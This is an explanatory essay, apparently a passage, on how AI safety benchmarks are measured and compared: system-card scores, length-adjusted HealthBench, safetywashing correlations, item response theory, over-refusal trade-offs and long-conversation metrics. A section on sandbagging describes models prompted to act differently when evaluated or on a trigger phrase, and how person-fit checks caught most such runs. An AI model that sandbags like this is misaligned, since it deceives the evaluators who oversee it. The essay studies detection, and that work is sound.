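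OpenAI's experts then watched, without offering any ideas, as Astra built working attacks on the browser and the core of an operating system. The definition requires "many" systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from a few targets. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its results may differ from OpenAI's because of the targets or because of elicitation, since OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at its highest effort setting. A cautious reading makes sense because a failed attack is weaker evidence of what Astra can do than a successful one.

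Anthropic used a similar kind of evidence to reach a lower rating. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model, on automated biology tests. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 weaker, partly because of a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, where it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are not much evidence, and a better prompt might have prevented this.

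### HealthBench and the length of answers

HealthBench measures capability and safety together in 5,000 health conversations. A grader checks each reply against expert-written criteria for safety, accuracy and communication. As in DoseBench, a gain in accuracy can offset a loss in safety when a single score combines them.

To set its penalty for long replies, OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness and estimated how much the score rises with length. For the main version of HealthBench, the formula is:

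adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (average length in characters − 2,000) / 500

The table combines scores from OpenAI's July and September cards.

| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

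GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score but the lowest adjusted score, because it lost 13.3 points for its long replies. From GPT-5 to Astra, the raw score fell by 6.2 points while the adjusted score rose by 0.6. OpenAI thinks HealthBench scores are close to the highest that noise in the test allows, and recommends its newer version for clinicians. On that version, Astra's adjusted score was 18.5 points above GPT-5's.

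The correction is crude because it deducts as much for an important warning as for padding of the same length. The straight line also can't hold for very short replies, since an empty one would get a bonus of about 12 points.

Anthropic reports a raw score of 67.1 for Opus 5, about 10 points above Astra's, but an adjusted score of 57.8, slightly below Astra's. If Anthropic used the same length penalty, Opus 5's replies averaged about 3,600 characters, twice the length of Astra's. Even the adjusted scores are not a fair comparison, because Anthropic ran its tests with its own grader, at maximum effort and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

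### Making the scores comparable

Two scores for the same model name can also differ because the testers used different settings. On the clinicians' version of HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had an adjusted score of 60.5 in July and 54.0 in August. The August model was a new version, and OpenAI compared it with its fast "Instant" models, so it may also have used less effort. We can't tell from the published scores how much each change contributed to the drop. Testers who want to compare safety with capability should run both kinds of test at the same effort setting, in addition to any runs at extreme settings, and keep four other things the same.

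The first is the model version. OpenAI took its August cybersecurity scores from near-final versions, explaining that it added no cybersecurity training afterwards. Anthropic's biology scores for Opus 5 could come from any of several versions, while most of its other tests used the final one. Both choices are reasonable for estimating maximum capability, but a direct comparison also needs capability scores for the released version.

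The system prompt can change how far apart two models appear. OpenAI gave models office tasks with opportunities to cause harm, such as leaking data or making unauthorised payments. Without instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, Sol caused harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the instructions that users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate went from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

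Both sets of tests should be run twice, once with external safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, turned off and once with them on. The first run measures the model itself, and the second measures the product users will get. Astra's published results on the newer software flaws reflect special access for security work, and OpenAI notes that they do not describe the default product.

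Testers should also run the old and new models at about the same time, with the same grader and scoring code, because developers change their tests between cards, as OpenAI did with its emotional reliance test. Scores in a published card can also change. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI revised the HealthBench scores because it had set up the test incorrectly.

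## What a set of safety benchmarks really measures

Once a tester has safety and capability scores for the same models at the same settings, the next step is to check whether the safety scores add information beyond the capability scores. If a safety score merely rises with general ability, a developer can raise it just by training a larger model. Comparing safety tests is also useful, because two tests labeled "safety" can rank the same models in quite different orders.

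### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large check of this kind. Its title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Ren, Basart and colleagues rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

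Ren and colleagues then ran principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others, so this one sum captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. This sum served as each model's capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

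They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.815.

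The table gives some of the results. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
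| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues call the underlying mistake a jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. ETHICS measures whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and larger models know more. The sycophancy test measures a propensity, and the more capable models in the study did worse on it. The researchers still advise against using the distinction between knowledge and propensity to guess which benchmarks track capability, because they found intuitive arguments to be a poor guide.

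Small design choices within a benchmark can affect what it measures as much as its subject does. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that can be answered from the text and others for which the text gives too little information. The correlation with capability was 0.77 for the answerable questions, which are close to ordinary reading comprehension, and −0.37 for the unanswerable ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting performance on the answerable questions as a safety result.

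The scoring formula can also make a safety metric track accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score but only 0.20 for calibration error alone.

A safety benchmark can measure something important even if its scores correlate highly with capability. People need truthful answers whether the truthfulness comes from safety training or from a bigger model. But a developer can't cite a higher score on such a benchmark as evidence of safety work, and researchers may do better to spend their time on problems that bigger models won't fix. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

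### Why the correlation depends on the models

Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training. A safety benchmark could therefore correlate with capability even if capability contributed nothing to safety. A reader called shash42 raised this objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a blog post by adamk, Ren and colleagues that summarises the study. shash42 added that researchers could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

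adamk, one of the study's authors, accepted that the correlations don't show cause and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The reply recommends calculating them within one class of models, meaning models that developers trained with the same mix of techniques. adamk still considers the correlations a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist in larger models.

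A tester can get some idea of how much the objection matters from a partial correlation, which estimates the relationship between two scores after removing what a third variable explains. If *r* is the correlation between safety and capability, and *s* and *c* are their correlations with release date, then:

partial correlation = (*r* − *s* × *c*) / √((1 − *s*²)(1 − *c*²))

Suppose *r* is 0.6, *s* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.8. The partial correlation is 0.04 / 0.43, or about 0.09, so nearly all of the original relationship could come from things that changed over time, including safety training. But release date is also a proxy for capability, so this calculation probably removes too much. Reporting both 0.6 and 0.09 gives readers a fairer picture than reporting either one alone.

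*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how unstable these correlations can be. The correlation between capability and the study's misalignment measure was −0.45 among the first 21 models, 0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 across all 40. Among models from the same developer, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks.

Chance explains part of this instability. With 26 models, as in *Safetywashing*, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.68, so benchmarks near the cut-off could belong on either side of it. A correlation of 0.8 has an interval of about 0.60 to 0.91, so the benchmarks at the top of the table are clearly related to capability. The true intervals are wider because many of the models come from the same few families and so are not independent.

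A correlation also leaves out how much the scores vary. If the weakest model scores 90% on a safety benchmark and the strongest 91%, the difference is too small to advertise as a breakthrough, even if the models rank in exactly the same order on capability. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested reporting the variation between models alongside the correlation, and adamk largely agreed.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks, grouped by the concept each is supposed to measure. Benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models in consistently similar orders. Benchmarks that shared a label of refusal, safety detection or bias often did not, and some correlations within these groups were close to zero or negative. The researchers don't attribute this to bad construction, since a concept such as bias may have many parts. But a buyer comparing two models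 could easily get opposite answers from two "bias" benchmarks.

### How item response theory works

Total scores hide which items a model passed, and those details help explain why two benchmarks disagree. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses every individual answer. It assumes that each test-taker has an ability, *θ*, and that each item has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of passing an item is:

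P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing an item is 50%. Discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises around that point as ability increases. In a safety test, a pass is usually a safe reply, and "ability" is the model's position on whatever scale the items measure. A model can have a high "ability" on a set of harmful requests because it refuses nearly everything.

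Suppose two items have a difficulty of 1, but Item A has a discrimination of 0.5 and Item B has a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 0 passes A 38% of the time and B 12% of the time. A model with an ability of 2 passes A 62% of the time and B 88% of the time. Item B therefore separates the two models much better. Nobody knows the abilities or item values in advance, so software estimates them together from a large table of passes and failures.

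The formula can also help choose the next item. An item's information, *a*² × P × (1 − P), measures how much it helps to estimate a model's ability. For a model with an ability of 1, Item B gives 16 times as much information as Item A. For a very safe model with an ability of 4, B gives only about a quarter as much as A, because the model is almost certain to pass it. Adaptive tests therefore choose each item based on the model's earlier answers.

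Ability estimates can separate models that look alike on a saturated benchmark. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on 1,000 attack prompts from Anthropic, but the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Failure counts already showed much of that difference, since a model that scores 0.957 fails 43 prompts and one that scores 0.999 fails one. Ability estimates and raw scores also ranked models in nearly the same order on all six benchmarks in the study (correlations of 0.97 or higher). For many comparisons, then, reporting failure rates instead of pass rates would work almost as well.

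### Eight benchmarks and three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight benchmarks totalling 5,255 items. Five of the benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions, and Health-ORSC covers health requests whose harmfulness depends on context. Each model answered each item once, and the researchers used each benchmark's own grading method.

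They estimated a separate ability for every model on every benchmark. They then used factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities called factors. This step needed a valid grade for every item, so it covered only 134 models.

If the eight benchmarks all measured one thing called safety, a single factor would explain most of the differences between models. It explained 47%. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors according to the benchmarks that went with them:

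| Factor | Benchmarks | Main correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench with SORRY-Bench 0.89; both with OR-Bench-Hard −0.77 to −0.67 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 with the refusal strictness factor |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 with each other; the factor has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness |

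The evidence for more than one factor is strong, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker. One standard measure of fit passed its usual threshold only with three factors (0.97, against 0.88 for two). Another method for choosing the number of factors gave two, as did one criterion when the researchers fitted the individual answers directly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude only that there are at least two factors.

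The factor names also need some caution. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, so it fits oddly under truthfulness. Only two of the eight, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are graded by string matching, which checks the reply for set phrases. The "contextual harm" factor may therefore partly reflect which models use those phrases. Regrading both sets with a language model would test this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the patterns, not as validated qualities.

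Capability research shows why factors need cautious interpretation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. The factor looked like general ability, but it also rose with the number of parameters, so it may partly measure model size. Principal component analysis, the method used in *Safetywashing*, has a further weakness because it treats quirks of one benchmark, such as its answer format, as part of the shared ability.

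Kearns built a model that treats size as an influence on several abilities and gives each task its own measurement error. It also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, not a straight line, as ability grows. The dominant factor split into two, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the curve seems to account for most of the change. On held-out tasks, the full model's average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64).

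The thesis covers only capability data. Its main lesson for safety is that a statistical factor can reflect something the researchers did not intend to measure, such as model size, release date or the grader. Testers should check for these before naming the factor.

### The trade-off between refusing and over-refusing

The negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard mean that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can raise a model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by making it more cautious about everything, and neither benchmark would show the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

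Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how many benchmarks measure each thing. Suppose Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones that look harmful, while Model B scores 80% on both. With one benchmark of each kind, A averages 67.5 and B averages 80. If the tester adds four more benchmarks of harmful requests and the models score the same on those, A's average rises to 85.8 and B's stays at 80, so A now ranks first even though the new benchmarks added no information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used five benchmarks of harmful requests and one of over-refusal, and they recommend reporting separate scores for benchmarks that measure different things.

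They also show that a plain average of opposed benchmarks is hard to measure efficiently, because the opposing scores partly cancel. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, a 25-item adaptive test reproduced the models' ranking on the plain average with a correlation of 0.79. After the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three pointed the same way, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so developers shouldn't call this measure of strictness a safety score.

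Correlations of −0.77 and −0.67 mean that strictness on harmful requests accounts for only about 45% to 59% of the variance in over-refusal. Some developers have made models that refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. A useful additional measure is therefore how many more harmless requests a model answers than the trend predicts from its refusal rate on harmful ones, because a model can't raise that number by being more cautious about everything.

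### What a short test can replace

Once researchers know which items separate models well, they can drop many of the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items using three-quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmarks. Model rankings based on the ten items had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings.

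The advantage over random sampling shrinks quickly as tests get longer. With 50 items, a random sample did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive selection greatly reduced the number of items needed on some benchmarks and did not reduce it on others. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 reproduced the ranking with a correlation above 0.9. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, about 556 random items reached that correlation, but the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000.

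Short tests suit repeated checks during training, when a developer wants to know whether the latest version has become stricter or looser. They are a poor basis for claims about rare failures, which take thousands of trials to measure however well the tester chooses the items. The item values also depend on which models the researchers tested. A once-useful item may be trivial for newer models, so the tester needs to re-estimate the values periodically. A short test also has every flaw of the benchmark it replaces, including bad graders and a poor match with real use.

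### Checking for sandbagging

Item response theory can also flag suspicious results. Suppose a model has an ability of 0 and answers two items with a discrimination of 1, one easy (difficulty −2) and one hard (difficulty 2). It has an 88% chance of passing the easy item and a 12% chance of passing the hard one. The chance that it passes only the easy item is about 78%, and the chance that it passes only the hard one is about 1.4%. Both results give a score of 50%, but the second is about 55 times less likely. Person-fit statistics, which examiners use to look for cheating, measure how improbable a model's whole pattern of answers is, given its ability.

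Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit can detect sandbagging, or deliberately performing differently on a test than one otherwise would. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for all 196 HarmBench items in the experiment. Others received it only for the category of harm where they were weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 10% of normal models.

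Person-fit flagged 90% of the runs in which models were extra cautious in their weakest category, and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one. The researchers caught 84% of these runs by comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. Together, the two checks flagged 94% to 97% of the runs in each of the three groups.

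Each group had only about 30 runs, and the models were following an instruction. The experiments did not include models that had learned to evade such checks, and a model that works out on its own that it is being tested could be much harder to catch. The ability check also needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, which a new model doesn't have. Even with one, a developer's real safety improvements could shift later estimates in the same way as uniform sandbagging.

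False alarms weaken the evidence a flag provides, as they do in the search for rare conversations. If 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and a check catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only about one in three flagged models is sandbagging. Flagging a model when either check does will produce at least as many false alarms as using person-fit alone. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at the model's answers, but weak evidence of deception.

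Stored answers also help detect when an online service changes the model behind a name without telling anyone. The researchers collected fresh answers to 500 items from 16 services and correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models among them. One service's answers to TruthfulQA differed from its own answers two months earlier on 33.6% of items, while repeat sampling would explain only 2.0%. A tester who compared safety scores from before such a change with capability scores from after it would be comparing two different models.

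### Scoring too much and too little as failures

The two-parameter formula assumes that more is always better. That works for arithmetic, but a model can be too strict as well as too lax. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who speak of an "ideal band" for a propensity, turn the idea into a formula by multiplying two curves. One rises as the propensity passes the lower edge of the band, and the other falls as it passes the upper edge:

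P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − lower edge)) × σ(*a*(upper edge − *θ*))

Here σ(*x*) is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), and *A* rescales the curve so that its peak is 100%. The curve is also steeper for narrow bands. In the example of a certain $10 against two gambles, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a starting slope of 1, a model in the middle of the band always succeeds, a model at either edge succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model two points outside the band succeeds about 4% of the time.

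The width of the band depends on the item. For example, a model biased toward red might have to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried out the formula by using system prompts to push 12 models to different levels of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted and answering beyond one's knowledge. In most cases the estimates closely followed the prompts. The researchers then checked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right on six existing benchmarks, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding propensities to capabilities improved the score by 0.019 for an unseen benchmark, which was statistically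 significant, and by 0.0015 for new questions from familiar benchmarks, which was not. Both gains are small, and the benchmarks did not measure harm.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, agreeableness and need for power. They published a scoring guide for each and 8,376 test items. GPT-4o wrote each item to fit an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then assigned bands without seeing the intended ones. It matched both edges of the band exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one level on 83.2%. This shows that the two models apply the guides similarly, but the bands could still be wrong because there is no independent answer to check them against. The researchers have not yet used the items to estimate any model's propensities.

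Refusal strictness is not among the 28, although it would fit the formula well. A question about how much paracetamol is dangerous needs a middle level of strictness, because a refusal would fail a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, while a detailed account of lethal doses could help a suicidal person overdose. A tester could ask clinicians to mark the acceptable range of strictness for each request, then estimate where a model falls. Unlike a single failure rate, the result would show whether the model's failures come from too much caution or too little.

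### Checking a new safety metric

A tester can check a new metric against existing ones before publishing it. The tester first chooses the models, and should fix the list before seeing any results so that nobody can adjust it to get a better correlation. The list should be long and include several models from each of several developers. Even with 134 models, the interval around a correlation of 0.4 is about 0.25 to 0.53.

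The tester then needs to know how noisy the metric is. One way to find out is to split the items into two random halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Adjusting the result for the full length of the test gives its reliability, which is 1 for a test without noise. Noise weakens the metric's correlations with other tests. The highest expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so a new metric with a reliability of 0.6 and an older test with 0.8 would reach only about 0.69 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

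Saturation can also undermine the comparison. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models with scores for resisting jailbreaks refused every request, so the test could not rank those 11 against each other. Testers should drop a saturated test or replace it with a harder one.

The new metric is then compared with general capability, the closest existing tests of the same quality, and a test of the opposite failure. For refusals, the opposite failure is over-refusal. The existing tests should use a different kind of grader from the new metric, otherwise the scores could agree only because the graders share a quirk. In the table, a high score on the over-refusal test means that the model answers harmless requests.

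| Capability | Nearest tests | Opposite test | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Any | Any | The metric mostly tracks general ability. Compare only models of similar capability. |
| Low | High | Strongly negative | The metric measures strictness. Publish it only alongside the over-refusal score. |
| Low | High | Near zero | The metric probably measures a distinct safety quality. |
| Low | Low | Near zero | The metric measures something new, or mostly noise. Check its reliability. |
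| Strongly negative | Any | Any | The problem grows with capability. Expect worse scores from the next model. |

Suppose a new test of harmful requests has a correlation of 0.15 with capability, 0.85 with HarmBench and −0.70 with OR-Bench-Hard. The low correlation with capability is desirable, but the test ranks models much as HarmBench does and, like HarmBench, doesn't penalize them for refusing harmless requests. Adding it to a set that already includes HarmBench would mainly give strictness more weight. A correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, and StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test, is more useful. Because the two tests use different settings, their agreement suggests that compliance with harmful requests carries over from one setting to the other.

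A high correlation between safety scores and capability may mean that the safety benchmark measures capability, but it could also come from the safety training of newer models. Recalculating the correlation within each developer's models helps to separate the two explanations. These correlations can't show whether a safety score predicts behaviour in real use.

These correlations can also change over time. According to adamk and colleagues, TruthfulQA scores were less closely related to model size among weaker models than among later ones. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their largest models, WMDP's strong negative correlation could weaken or reverse. Ren and colleagues therefore advise testers to recalculate the correlations whenever developers adopt new training methods.

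## Measuring safety over long conversations

A safety score usually describes a single reply, but people can talk to a chatbot for hours. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, a user who mentions suicide first gets a hotline number, but much later in the same chat gets an answer that breaks the company's rules, which a test of only the first reply would miss.

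A language model's first reply is weak evidence of how safe its fiftieth will be. The model's only record of a conversation is the transcript, which the software feeds back to it each time the user sends a message, so the fiftieth reply responds to a very different text that includes 49 earlier replies. If one of those replies partly complied with a harmful request, the model continues from a transcript that contains that partial compliance.

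Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation of 50 replies has a 39% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. A good test should separate this effect from any real decline in the model's behaviour.

### Fixed transcripts, scripts and simulated users

The cheapest design to run is a fixed transcript, in which every model gets the same conversation and writes only the last reply. OpenAI's standard tests work this way. Because all models respond to the same text, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt, and other testers can repeat the test exactly. But another model wrote the earlier replies, so the test doesn't measure whether a more careful model would have steered the conversation elsewhere sooner.

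A harsher test starts from a transcript in which an earlier model has already replied badly, for example by agreeing with a user's delusion for 20 messages. This lets testers measure recovery without waiting for failures, but it doesn't measure how often the new model would get into that situation. Suppose Model A recovers in 70% of these transcripts and Model B in 50%. If A's own conversations go wrong 10% of the time and B's 2%, then A fails to recover in 3% of all conversations and B in 1%, although A did better on the test.

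Testers can also script the user's messages and let the model write all of its own replies. The model's earlier replies then become part of the context for its later ones, but the user's next message may make no sense after an unexpected reply.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation and can react to the tested model's replies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests with simulated users for extended conversations about mental health. Evaluators have less control over these tests, because two models that start from the same scenario may end up in quite different conversations. The results also depend on how well the simulated user imitates a person.

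| Design | What it controls | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript, new last reply | Every model answers the same text | The model didn't write the earlier replies |
| Transcript with an earlier model's bad replies | How far the conversation has gone wrong | Ignores how often the model would get there |
| Scripted user, new replies throughout | What the user says, and when | The user can't react |
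| Simulated user | The scenario and the user's instructions | The user may not behave like a person |

Using fixed transcripts and simulated users together works better than using either alone. The transcripts can show whether a new version of the model handles known situations worse than before, and the simulated users can show whether it gets into new ones.

### Choosing what to count

Even when the test design is settled, the same conversations can be scored very differently. Suppose two models each have ten conversations of 20 replies. Model A gives no harmful replies in nine conversations, but in the tenth, every reply from the eleventh onward is harmful. Model B gives one harmful reply in every conversation, always the eighth.

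| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply safe | 90% | 100% |
| Share of replies that are safe | 95% | 95% |
| Conversations with no violation | 90% | 0% |
| First violation, where there is one | Reply 11 | Reply 8 |
| Next reply safe after the first violation | 0 of 1 | 10 of 10 |

Which model is safer depends on the harm. If the harmful reply gives instructions for suicide, a single reply is enough to cause the harm, so Model B is far worse. If the harm comes from a chatbot agreeing with a delusion for an hour, Model A's single bad conversation may matter more than Model B's ten brief lapses. The tester should therefore choose the main measure when defining the harm, before seeing any scores.

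The last-reply measure is the easiest to grade, but it would miss all ten of Model B's violations. The share of safe replies uses all the data but doesn't show how the violations cluster. The share of conversations with no violation is closer to what a user experiences, but it falls as conversations get longer, so it is hard to interpret without the conversation length.

Many conversations never have a violation, so the average turn of first violation is misleading if testers count only the conversations that fail. A model that fails in 1 of 100 conversations, at reply 3, would look worse than a model that fails in 50 of them, at reply 15 on average. A survival curve avoids this problem by showing the share of all conversations that are still free of violations after each reply. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

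A model can seem to improve over long conversations even if its behaviour never changes, because conversations differ in difficulty and the difficult ones fail early. The chance that a conversation with no failures so far will fail at the next reply is therefore an unreliable measure of whether the model's behaviour declines. Suppose a model fails a third of its replies in one conversation out of ten and never fails in the others. Its chance of failing the first reply is 3.3%. Among conversations with no failures after five replies, the chance of failing the next one is only 0.5%, because most of the difficult conversations have already failed. To avoid this problem, testers can follow groups of similar conversations separately.

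Recovery rates have a similar problem. Testers can measure recovery only in conversations that went wrong, and a safer model may have only a few of those, probably the hardest ones. Its recovery rate could then look worse than that of a model that fails in easier cases and then corrects itself.

Testers can also record when a model first takes a protective step, such as questioning the purpose of a request. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise such concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models did. A model that asks early why someone wants to track another person's phone is less likely to have already given away useful details.

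### OpenAI's simulated conversations

OpenAI reported results from its simulated users in August 2026, in the system card for the updated GPT-5.6 models. The tests cover three subjects, and the simulated users are realistic but adversarial. As with its standard tests, OpenAI built the scenarios around cases that its existing models had handled badly. It grades every reply, rather than only the last as in the standard tests, and reports the share that comply with its policies.

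| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

Only the drop in the self-harm score, from 0.967 to 0.901, was statistically significant. Sol still scored higher than the May version, so whether it looks better or worse depends on which earlier model it is compared with. On OpenAI's standard self-harm test, which grades only the last reply, the June version scored 0.937 and Sol 0.934, so a developer that ran only this test would have seen almost no change.

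Even when most replies are safe, many conversations can contain a violation. If replies were independent, the chance that a 20-reply conversation contains no violation would be 0.967²⁰, or 51%, for the June version and 0.901²⁰, or 12%, for Sol. The 6.6-point gap between the published scores would become a 39-point gap between the shares of conversations with no violation.

But replies in one conversation are not independent, so the violations are concentrated in fewer conversations. The table shows the size of this effect for conversations of 20 replies.

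| How the violations are distributed | Clean conversations at 0.967 | Clean conversations at 0.901 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over as many conversations as possible | 34% | 0% |
| Independent | 51% | 12% |
| In a minority of conversations, where a third of the replies are violations | 90% | 70% |
| In conversations where every reply is a violation | 97% | 90% |

All four rows match the published scores. The third row is probably closer to the truth than the second, but OpenAI does not report how the violations cluster or how many replies a conversation contains. OpenAI could settle this by publishing both the share of safe replies and the share of conversations with no violation.

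Clustering also increases the number of conversations a tester needs. Detecting a drop from 0.967 to 0.901 takes about 220 independent replies per model, which would be 11 conversations of 20 replies if replies within a conversation were independent. In the table's third row, their correlation is about 0.3, so each model needs about 74 conversations.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were "over 95%" reliable on a set of difficult long conversations, but it did not say whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If it meant replies, and failures were independent from one reply to the next, then at 95% about 36% of 20-reply conversations would have had no failures.

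### Why the online tests disagreed

When OpenAI tried Sol with real users, it found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would continue monitoring after launch to investigate why the two results differed.

One explanation is that the simulated users behave in ways that real users rarely do, so Sol's weakness seldom matters in practice. The product's safeguards could also be the explanation, since OpenAI tests the model without them. In that case, an online test would show that the product had not become less safe, even if the model had.

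The online test may also have been too small to detect the change. Suppose the rate of bad replies to messages about suicide rose from 0.5% to 1.5%. The tester would need about 1,550 such messages for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this. OpenAI estimates that one message in 2,000 is about suicide, so each model would need about 3 million messages in total. That is not many for a service with more than 900 million weekly users. But if the change appeared only late in long conversations, and one in 100 of the messages about suicide came at that stage, each model would need about 310 million messages. OpenAI has not published the size of its experiment.

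Until someone checks a sample of long real conversations, the offline result is a good reason to keep looking for a problem, but it isn't evidence that real users received three times as many bad replies. Self-harm failures are serious enough that a null result from mostly short conversations shouldn't be a reason to dismiss the offline result.

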